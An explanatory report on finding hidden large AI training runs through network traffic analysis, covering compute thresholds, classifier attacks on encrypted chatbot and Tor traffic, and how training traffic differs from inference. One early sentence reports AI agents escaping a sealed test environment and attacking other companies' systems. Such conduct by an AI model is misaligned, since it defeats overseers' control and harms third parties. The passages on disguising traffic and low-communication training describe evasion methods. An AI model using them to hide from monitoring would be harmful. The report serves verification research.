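# Detecting hidden large-scale computation by network traffic analysis, and hiding it by encryption and distribution

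## Why anyone would look for hidden AI computation

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who communicates with whom, when and how much, without reading the content. It might reveal a large AI project that its operator wants to keep secret, though the operator might defeat it by encrypting the work and spreading it over many sites. Detection matters because governments have begun to attach legal duties to very large AI computations, and some researchers want to ban the largest ones. These rules can be enforced against dishonest operators only if someone can find the computations they don't report.

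### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Computers run the model on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The whole process is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, without changing the weights. A detector that cannot distinguish training from inference will flag every busy chatbot service.

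Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Analysts usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. A cluster is a group of chips networked to share one job. Chips that share a training run have to keep exchanging intermediate results, which creates traffic that a network observer can analyze.

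FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. A small cluster can in principle complete a large run, given enough years.

### How large is "large"?

The strictest limits come from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. No government has adopted it. Two existing laws set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes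 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies above 10^26 FLOP. Both laws impose duties on developers above these thresholds rather than banning the training, and both depend mainly on developers to count and report their own FLOP.

The exponents make it hard to see how much these targets differ, so the last two columns below convert each threshold into the number of H100 chips that would reach it in 90 days at half their peak speed, and the price of those chips. The prices use the 2025 rate that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for sixteen chips.

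| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | H100s for 90 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 3 | $90,000 |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | 260 | $8 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification and safety duties | 2,600 | $80 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | 26,000 | $800 million |

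A project at the threshold in California's SB 53 needs an industrial site, while one at the treaty's upper limit could fit into a corner of an ordinary data centre. The claim that nobody could hide a large training run may therefore be true for SB 53 and false for the treaty, and it means little without a figure for "large".

The treaty also limits hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full capacity reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so anyone who stays under the hardware limit is too slow to break the training limit. That reasoning fails if many small clusters can pool their work, and the drafters knew this. Their definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips with fast links between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are.

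Two complications make any fixed number shaky. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much arithmetic went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for FLOP as a proxy. The proxy also drifts. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. After three years at that pace, a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 achieves today, and the thing to be found would have shrunk by a factor of 27. (This is why their treaty restricts research into better algorithms as well, probably its most contentious part.)

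### Why the question is live in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) put the number of signatories that day at 1,134, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The timing helped the letter and may have been deliberate. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents broke out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the systems of at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

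The blogger thezvi reproduced the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that automating AI research could push progress beyond human understanding and control, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back joint work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they do not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

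The signatories did not list the tools they had in mind. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of ability appear in a given jurisdiction, and that probably requires knowing who is training what. thezvi reports that one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, specifically asked for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

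Washington's response has been uneven. In early August the administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that in mid-September President Trump dismissed growing calls for guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he announced an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

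Between those two announcements, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described a summit without major breakthroughs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

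Reviews and hotlines deal with models and incidents that somebody chooses to disclose. They offer no obvious way to find a training run that its operator conceals, which limits what governments can agree on. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification would let each country commit with more confidence that the other is keeping its word. A government that cannot check has good reason to suspect that restraint would let its rival take the lead.

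### Three different jobs

Talk of "detecting secret training" tends to run together three jobs that call for different evidence.

One task is to find a site that nobody knows about. The searcher expects no cooperation and has to pick the site out of a vast amount of innocent activity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten verification methods. Five need no consent from the suspected country: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Network traffic analysis is not among the ten. The list is not presented as complete, so the omission proves nothing, but it suggests that traffic was not the obvious place to start.

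Another job is to find out whether the chips at a known site are training models or serving customers, how large the run is, and whether the owner has described it truthfully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking the uses that an owner declares and checking that those uses account for all the computing at the site. One of its six layers of verification consists of network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Detection looks much easier with this kind of access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway unseen by air-traffic control. The comparison is reasonable for a known site that admits inspectors, but it does not apply to a site that nobody has found or to a classified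 site whose owner turns inspectors away.

The remaining job is to prove that several sites are working together. Each site may be known, lawful and below every limit, so that the violation lies entirely in the connection between them and an inspector could visit each one and find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues group large, decentralised collections of chips with hidden data centres, which makes sense for a treaty lawyer, but the two are quite different to detect. A hidden data centre can be detected, if at all, by its size, whereas a scattered project has to communicate between sites. In principle, this is the job that traffic analysis suits best, because the dispute is about communication between the sites.

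### Hits and false alarms

A detector's accuracy is measured by its hit rate, the share of real cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it flags. Both are needed because a detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

The false-alarm rate matters most when real cases are rare. Suppose that 5 covert projects hide among 10,000 computing sites, and that a detector catches 90% of covert projects and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will flag four or five of the covert projects and about 100 innocent sites, so only about one flag in 23 will be right. Most flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.04%. The same detector's flags would be far more reliable in a group of 20 sites, one of them suspect, where it would raise a false alarm only about once in five rounds of testing.

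Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor tests one innocent site every day, and each test independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the site has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The consequences of a false alarm also vary. At a data centre whose owner has accepted monitoring, it leads to an awkward question and perhaps an extra inspection. In a search of the open internet, it could mean accusing a foreign government of cheating.

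Speed also matters. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and a detector that needs six months of data is of little use against a run that takes three months.

A detector's hit rate is also hard to measure. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities run by states probably do not exist yet. If so, researchers have no confirmed example on which to test a detector. They must use staged runs, or ordinary runs whose operators had no particular reason to hide them, so the measured hit rate is likely to be higher than the rate for runs that are actually hidden.

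### Who might hide

A company might conceal a run to avoid regulatory duties or a delay, or to keep it secret from a rival. It has money and skilled staff, and if it already sells AI services, it also has plenty of legitimate computing to hide the run among. But it is subject to some country's laws, so courts can demand its documents. Its suppliers also keep records of chips and electricity, and any of its employees might talk. Outsiders often know where a company's computers are but are unsure what they are running.

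Criminal groups have less to spend. A few may be able to afford $8 million worth of chips, but almost certainly not $800 million worth. Most would also have little reason to train a large model from scratch. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. Adapting an open model takes far less computation, which is why the draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. A system built to detect very large training runs would therefore be of little use against criminals.

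Hidden computation is especially hard to detect when a state is behind it. Scher and colleagues worry both about countries that stay outside an agreement and about countries that sign one and then run a covert project. They expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips from the start. A state can pay from secret budgets, classify a site, and silence the employees a whistleblower programme depends on. It may also make its own chips, which would then not appear in customs records. Wasil and colleagues concede that a determined adversary could disguise a data centre as another energy-hungry plant or divide the computing among smaller sites. Baker and colleagues nonetheless judge verification against such an adversary, and conclude that it could eventually work. However, they consider only computation that uses thousands of chips for months, and they say that the technical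 layers will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

A state can also control the domestic networks that carry its project's data, so a foreign observer analyzing traffic may see only what crosses the border.

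## What traffic analysis is and what encrypted traffic still reveals

Traffic analysis is older than computers. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013), a US National Security Agency booklet, defines it as the study of the "external" features of communications and compares it to studying someone's post without opening it. If many of the envelopes come from doctors and insurance companies, the recipient is probably ill. On computer networks, metadata such as the sender, recipient, time and size is the equivalent of the writing on the envelope.

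Several other kinds of eavesdropping target the content. Codebreaking recovers the text of an encrypted message without the key. Wiretapping intercepts a line, usually to hear what people say, though an analyst can also use a tap just to log who calls whom. Packet inspection automatically reads data as it crosses a network, for instance to find banned words or known viruses, and encryption defeats most of it. Traffic analysis doesn't need the content, so encryption alone doesn't stop it.

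### From radio to the internet

Radio made traffic analysis important, because anyone within range can listen. Danezis and Clayton (2007), in *Introducing Traffic Analysis*, note that in the first naval action of the First World War a British ship cut Germany's transatlantic cables, which forced Germany to use radio. On the Western Front, headquarters communicated with their units by radio. Analysts located the transmitters, worked out which ones reported to which, and so reconstructed an army's organisation without reading its messages. Borrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that in 1917 and 1918 analysts used these methods to locate 50 to 60 percent of the German divisions and military groupings on the British front.

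Armed forces soon learned to mislead the analysts. On the morning of the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Rear Admiral Thomas Jackson, the Royal Navy's director of operations, saw a report that placed the callsign DK in the port of Wilhelmshaven. When he asked whose it was, his analysts said it belonged to Admiral von Scheer, the commander of the German fleet. Jackson didn't wait to learn that Scheer used a different callsign at sea and left DK behind to disguise his movements. He wrongly took the report, which was accurate about the callsign, to mean that Scheer was still in port.

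Danezis and Clayton acknowledge that traffic analysis yields poorer information than reading the messages would. But it is cheaper, because computers can collect and process traffic data automatically, while breaking ciphers takes great effort and often fails. Armed forces therefore often use traffic analysis to decide what deserves closer and more expensive attention.

By the 2000s, researchers had found similar weaknesses in encrypted internet traffic. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, sends each keystroke separately during an interactive session. An observer can count the characters in a password, and the typing rhythm helps to narrow down what they are. An observer could also use file sizes to work out which company's report an investment banker was downloading over an encrypted connection.

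### What an observer can see, and from where

The internet carries data in packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes. Each has a header containing the sender's and the recipient's addresses. TLS, the standard encryption for websites and apps, scrambles the contents but leaves the addresses legible, since the network needs them to deliver the packet. It also hardly changes the size of the data. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as a formula:

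size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is the encrypted version, and C is a small constant. An observer who cannot decrypt the traffic can still see the addresses, the total volume, and the time, size and direction of every packet.

How much of this an observer can see depends on where they are. Someone on the same Wi-Fi or office network can often tell individual devices apart. An internet provider carries everything its customer sends and receives over that connection, although the devices in a home usually share one address. An observer on a long-distance cable or at an exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another, sees the mixed traffic of many users, but only the part that takes that route. The volume there is so large that operators often keep only flow records, which give the two addresses, start time, duration and number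 of bytes for each flow of traffic. The chips in an ordinary AI cluster communicate mostly within one building, and only an observer on the local network can see traffic that stays inside it.

### How a classifier turns packets into a guess

Modern traffic analysis mostly relies on classifiers, programs that learn from examples how to sort things into categories. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. The attacker first carries out each activity of interest many times, records the encrypted traffic, and labels each recording with the activity that produced it. Software then reduces each recording to a list of numbers, such as the average packet size or the gaps between packets. The classifier learns which combinations of numbers go with which label, then picks the best-fitting label for each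 new, unlabeled recording.

The researchers sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten language models, and trained a classifier to tell from the encrypted traffic which model was answering. The classifier was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. This was a "closed world" test, in which the true answer is always on the attacker's list. In an "open world" test, the classifier must also recognise traffic that matches nothing on the list, which is harder and closer to real surveillance.

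The classifier reached 94% accuracy using only the pattern of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. It reached only 30% using total volume and direction, and 48% using transmission rates. This puts an observer who has only flow records at a disadvantage, because a flow record keeps roughly the volume and average rate but not the bursts.

### Websites in the laboratory and on the real network

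Researchers have tested traffic analysis most thoroughly on website fingerprinting, which means working out which website a person is visiting. The usual target is Tor, a network that passes encrypted traffic through three volunteer-run relays so that no single relay knows both the user and the destination. Tor also cuts data into pieces of equal size, so an attacker must rely mainly on their direction and timing.

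The attacks appear very effective in the laboratory. On one widely used set of recordings, covering 95 websites, a classifier called Deep Fingerprinting detects 94% of visits to the listed sites. When there are ten other visits for every visit to a listed site, about 95% of its flags are correct. But automated browsers made those recordings under steady conditions, loading one page at a time.

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, ran the first test on genuine Tor traffic. They trained a classifier at an exit relay, the last of the three relays in a Tor connection, where the destination's domain name is visible. Over one week they observed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites. Accuracy exceeded 95% when they monitored five popular sites, but fell below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100. In a test with five monitored sites, a classifier trained on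 automated visits, as in laboratory studies, scored 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while one trained on genuine traffic scored 0.52. The 0.52 came from the most favourable of ten sets of five sites. They concluded that attacks on more than a small set of sites are probably infeasible in practice.

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, reply that this design handicapped the attacker unnecessarily. A domain name does not identify the page, so the classifier had to learn very different pages under one label. It was also trained on traffic from one end of Tor but had to classify traffic at the other, where timing and packet order differ. A real attacker could visit the pages of interest and record the traffic at the end where the attack would take place. Shadbeh and colleagues did this for 103 pages, using their own relay at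 the user's end, and mixed in real users' traffic as background. Deep Fingerprinting, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, detected 92% of the monitored visits. With ten other visits for every monitored one, 96% of its flags were correct.

Two newer classifiers, which had beaten Deep Fingerprinting in the laboratory, caught only 3% and 0.4% of the monitored visits in the same test. Both depended heavily on timing, and the connection from Australia was much slower. Their detection rates recovered once the training data included visits from both countries.

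The newer study is probably the better guide to what a patient attacker can do with a fixed list of pages. It still somewhat overstates the attacker's ability, because the monitored visits were automated and data cleaning kept only about 1% of the background connections. Its results also depend on there being ten other visits for every monitored one. With a thousand, only about a fifth of the same classifier's flags would be correct at the same setting.

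An observer who sees only part of the traffic also detects less. Tor can now split a page load over two routes, and a relay on one of them detects about 52% of visits to monitored sites if it keeps false alarms to 0.5%. A relay with a faster connection, which attracts more of the traffic, detects 88%.

### Data disguised as video calls

Unlike people who visit websites over Tor, the operator of a covert project might well disguise its traffic as something innocent. *Effective Detection of Multimedia Protocol Tunneling using Machine Learning* (Barradas, Santos and Rodrigues, 2018) tested three tools designed to disguise traffic in this way to get past censors. One, Facet, plays a forbidden video inside a Skype call, so that a censor sees only an encrypted call.

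The researchers recorded 60 seconds of each of 1,000 Facet calls and 1,000 simulated ordinary calls. The best statistical test then in use wrongly flagged 45% of the ordinary calls when set to catch 90% of the Facet calls. A classifier built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, also caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 2%. The most useful packets for distinguishing the calls were between 115 and 195 bytes long, a range typical of call audio. Another tool, DeltaShaper, was harder to detect. Catching 90% of its traffic meant wrongly flagging 14% of ordinary calls.

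The rates for Facet held when ordinary calls in the test outnumbered Facet calls by a hundred to one. But at that ratio even a 2% false-alarm rate produces more than twice as many false alarms as hits.

The classifier also needed recordings of Facet traffic. Barradas and colleagues tried three methods that look for anything unusual without using labelled examples of disguised traffic. They measured how often each method ranked a disguised call as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where random guessing scores 50%. The highest score against any disguising tool was 71%, and many scores were below 60%. With labelled examples, the score against Facet was 99%.

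These numbers are for tools from the 2010s. In 2020 Barradas and other researchers presented a successor, Protozoa, which matched the packet pattern of a real call much more closely. Similar classifiers did little better than chance against it. Decision trees trained on labelled recordings are still a standard method, including in studies of chatbots.

### Chatbot conversations

A chatbot generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually sends the text to the user as it goes. The sizes of the encrypted packets therefore reflect the lengths of the tokens, and their timing reflects when the model produces them. A 2024 attack used the lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

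McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tried the narrower task of detecting one sensitive topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to a chatbot 100 times. For background they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested whether the classifiers could recognise the other 20. They repeated this for 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

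The first column below is a score that rises as a classifier catches more target conversations and falls as it raises more false alarms. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and random guessing gets roughly 50%. The second column is a projection for a spy who wants to catch half of the target conversations when only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic.

| Model and host | Score | Projected share of flags that are right |
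|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 0.0% |

Thirteen of the 28 models scored 98% or more. GPT-4o mini appears twice in the table, and the gap between its two scores suggests that the score depends on how the host sends text as well as on the model.

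The projections are much less reliable than the scores. A figure of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test was far too small to show that it would raise none among 10,000 conversations. Four models share a figure of 10.5%, which a single false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce. One more false alarm could therefore have lowered a figure from 100% to 10.5%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the research, warns that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates.

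McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft also adopted, adds random text of varying length to the messages. On Microsoft's servers, it lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. The projections support this, because for every model that scored below 94%, at least 99% of flags would be wrong if the spy wanted to catch half of the target conversations.

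The fixes don't protect everyone who uses these models through another company's product. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. They used medical and legal applications themselves, collected about 10,000 samples for each field, and trained classifiers that identified the topic of a conversation with about 90% accuracy.

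### Short lists and good examples

In all the successful attacks, the attacker had a fairly short list of possibilities and could record examples of them in advance. A longer list makes the task harder, though the size of the effect varies. When Pouryousef and colleagues lengthened their list from five language models to twenty, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92%. But people can ask a chatbot anything, so success in identifying a prompt depends on whether it appears in the attacker's training data, according to *SkillWatermark* (2026).

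The training examples also have to come from conditions similar to those in which the classifier will be used. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. It was right 83% of the time when the agents were organised as they had been in the training examples. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on agents that communicated directly and tested on agents coordinated by a central planner, or the reverse. A classifier trained on one company's computing cluster may do as poorly on another's.

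Both conditions are easiest to meet at a data centre whose owner has accepted monitoring. The chips there do only a few kinds of work, and the owner can run a sample of each for inspectors to record. Either condition would be hard to meet in a search of the open internet.

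## How a training run shows in network traffic

A training run repeats the same short cycle of work, called a step, many thousands of times, and its network traffic repeats with it. In each step, the chips run the model forward on a batch of text, measure its errors, and then work backwards through the model to compute the gradients. These are numbers, one for each weight, that give the direction and size of the adjustment the weight needs. A 90-day run with ten-second steps has nearly 780,000 steps.

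A small model can go through the whole cycle on one chip, without a network, but a large model doesn't fit. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters (weights), which fills about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone, and a single chip has only tens to a few hundred gigabytes. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, and how they divide it determines what crosses the network.

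### What crosses the network during a step

To show the sizes involved, Avesani and colleagues take a model with only 128 million parameters and divide the work among eight chips in several ways.

With data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The copies would become different if each were updated only from its own text, so the chips average their gradients before adjusting the weights. In the example, each chip first processes 65,536 tokens without data from the others. Then all eight exchange 256 MB of gradients, two bytes for each parameter.

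The software often arranges this exchange as a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into eight pieces and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After seven rounds every chip holds one piece summed over all eight chips, and seven more rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. With p chips and M bytes of gradients, each chip sends

2 × (p − 1)/p × M

bytes, or 448 MB in the example. With many chips the figure approaches 2M. Developers can save memory by storing only a share of the weights on each chip and fetching the rest when needed. In its fullest form this raises the traffic by about half and spreads it over the step, with exchanges before the forward pass, before the backward pass and at the end.

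Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Text passes through a model's layers in order, so a chip that holds the first few layers sends its intermediate results to the chip that holds the next few. Gradients of those results later return along the same path. Each transfer in the example is about 50 MB. That size depends on the amount of text and the width of the layers, whereas the size of a data-parallel exchange depends on the number of parameters. Developers usually split the batch into smaller pieces so that chips spend less time waiting, which makes the transfers smaller and more frequent but leaves the total amount of data the same.

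Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips. The chips combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, they exchange 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Only very fast links can keep up, so developers usually keep this traffic inside one machine, where the chips have dedicated connections. Traffic kept there never reaches the network switches, and recording it takes specialised hardware.

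Large runs combine these methods, typically using tensor parallelism within each machine and pipeline and data parallelism between machines. An observer at the switches therefore sees mostly intermediate results passing between pipeline stages and, around the end of each step, a surge of gradients.

If the whole run is at one site, someone outside the building can't see the traffic between the chips. Meta (2024) describes a dedicated "backend" network that links the chips for training, separate from the "frontend" network that brings in training data and carries away logs and saved copies of the model.

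### Why the traffic is so regular

Ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in bulk but random in detail, because it depends on what many customers are doing. Training traffic is predictable in detail too. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's structure and the division of work fix which chips communicate, how much they send and in what order. In the paper's profile of a model with 7 billion parameters, pipeline traffic forms rectangular blocks of constant bandwidth. Data-parallel traffic rises and falls in steps, because the chips with the last layers finish their backward pass first and begin exchanging gradients while the others are still computing.

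Step length varies between runs. Ye and colleagues put it at a few seconds for mainstream training, while *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives about 30 seconds as typical on Alibaba's training cloud. Step length stays nearly constant within a run because every step involves the same amount of work.

Each chip also exchanges data with the same few others throughout a job. It communicates only with the chips that share its part of the work, and the division of work doesn't change once the job has started. In a 512-chip example from Liu and colleagues, each chip needs a network connection to only nine others.

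Volume is the other distinctive feature. Meta reports that training produces few flows, which switch on and off within milliseconds and can each use the full speed of a network card while on. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) measured the training of an image-recognition model on a test network. Even over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds, the peak rate was more than 60 times the average.

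Simulation supports the claim that training traffic is regular. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) calculates that skipping the steady stretches of traffic could make simulating a GPT-type model's training 120 times faster. The estimated transfer times would be off by 1% on average.

None of these features is unique to AI training. For instance, a large weather simulation divides the map among many machines, which swap results with the same neighbours at every time step. A detector that looks only for heavy, periodic traffic within a fixed group could confuse the two.

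### How inference differs

A company that serves a model to many users also runs many copies of it, but the copies do not need to exchange data, because each answers its own users' questions and no weights change. Traffic between copies is therefore light, and traffic into and out of each copy follows user demand rather than repeating at the regular interval of a training step.

Training and inference traffic differ much less within a single copy of the model. Even for inference, one copy of a large model may occupy dozens of chips in several machines, and those chips constantly exchange intermediate results. A switch between those machines therefore carries heavy traffic during inference as well, so detecting training requires knowing or working out which chips belong to each copy.

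Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap between copies for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter its gradients come to 1.34 TB. They assume that a node (a tightly connected group of chips holding one copy) sends and receives that amount in every step and that a step takes ten seconds:

2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

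For inference they take a node of 72 chips. Each chip produces 10,000 tokens per second, and each token takes up two bytes:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training therefore needs about 190,000 times as much communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their estimates imprecise, and every input could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

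| Assumption | Training, bytes per second | Inference, bytes per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 190,000 |
| Steps take 30 seconds | 8.9 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 62,000 |
| Steps take 3 seconds | 8.9 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 620,000 |
| Gradients take one byte per parameter | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 93,000 |
| A training copy fills four nodes, which share its gradients | 6.7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 47,000 |
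| Many copies exchange gradients in a ring | 5.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 370,000 |
| Each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second | 2.7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^5 | 1,900,000 |
| Training changes only 1% of the weights | 2.7 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 1,900 |

The original estimate fits a ring of two model copies, where each copy sends M bytes. With many copies, each sends nearly twice as much. Using 30-second steps, one-byte gradients and four nodes per copy would together lower the ratio, but only to about 7,800. Errors in these inputs therefore don't change the conclusion that ordinary training produces far more network traffic than text inference.

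Changes in training methods are a bigger threat. LoRA, a technique for adapting a finished model, trains only a small fraction of the weights, and the last row of the table shows the effect. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so most of the computation is inference, with a small amount of conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit on communication would stop either method. Low-communication training, in which copies of the model work alone for many steps between exchanges, reduces the ratio directly.

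Inference has exceptions too. Images and video take up more bytes than text, and the operator has to load the model before inference can start. At two bytes per parameter, loading the 671-billion-parameter model moves as much data into a node as eleven days of text output at the assumed rate. But loading is rare and moves data in only one direction, whereas training sends gradients both ways in every step.

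Averages also hide how much of the training traffic is concentrated in short bursts. Suppose the node's 72 chips share the gradients equally and each has its own 400-gigabit network link, a speed Meta already uses. Sending 1.34 TB would then take about 0.4 seconds, and the links could be almost idle for the rest of a ten-second step. A monitor that records only one-minute averages would show moderate, steady use.

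### Finding training jobs in flow records

The most direct evidence that an observer can recognise training from metadata comes from *LLMPrism*, a maintenance tool by Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Cloud companies rent out thousands of chips to customers who keep the details of their training jobs private, so when a job slows down, the company needs to find the fault without looking inside the job. LLMPrism reconstructs what the chips are doing from flow records alone. The network switches supply these records by copying parts of passing packets to a separate server. Each record lists the flow's addresses, times and sizes, and the switches it passed through.

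LLMPrism first groups the chips that work together. It starts with each chip in a separate group and merges two groups whenever a flow connects them. At the end of a minute, chips that have communicated directly or through others are in the same group. Some jobs are still split across several groups, because traffic inside a machine never reaches the switches. LLMPrism then uses a map of the cluster to merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines. On an internal cluster of 2,880 chips, it found 19 training jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result manually with the customers.

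Next it finds the boundaries between steps. For each pair of communicating chips, it lists the time gaps between successive flows. These gaps are short within a step and much longer between steps. A statistical method for detecting sudden changes in a sequence marks a boundary where the confidence level is at least 95%. Flow records usually preserve little of the burst pattern, but the ones used here were detailed enough to provide several records per step.

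LLMPrism then counts the distinct flow sizes between each pair of chips within a step. Pipeline transfers are all the same size because each carries intermediate results of the same shape. A gradient exchange is so large that it usually splits into several flows of different sizes. If the most common count over the observed steps is one, LLMPrism labels the pair as pipeline parallelism. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data parallelism.

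Lost or incomplete records can make a data-parallel pair look like a pipeline pair. If chip A shares gradients with chip B, and B shares them with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group, so the software corrects any label that contradicts this. Jiang and colleagues tested the classification on five 1,024-chip jobs with known settings. With one minute of records, accuracy was 96% without the correction and 100% with it. With ten minutes of records, accuracy without the correction rose to 99.6%.

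Finally, LLMPrism builds a timeline for each chip. A burst of data-parallel traffic marks the end of each step, and the gaps between transfers roughly match the periods of computation. The researchers compared the result with a log that a standard profiling tool recorded inside another 1,024-chip job. The timings differed by no more than 0.3%, or about 30 milliseconds in a ten-second step.

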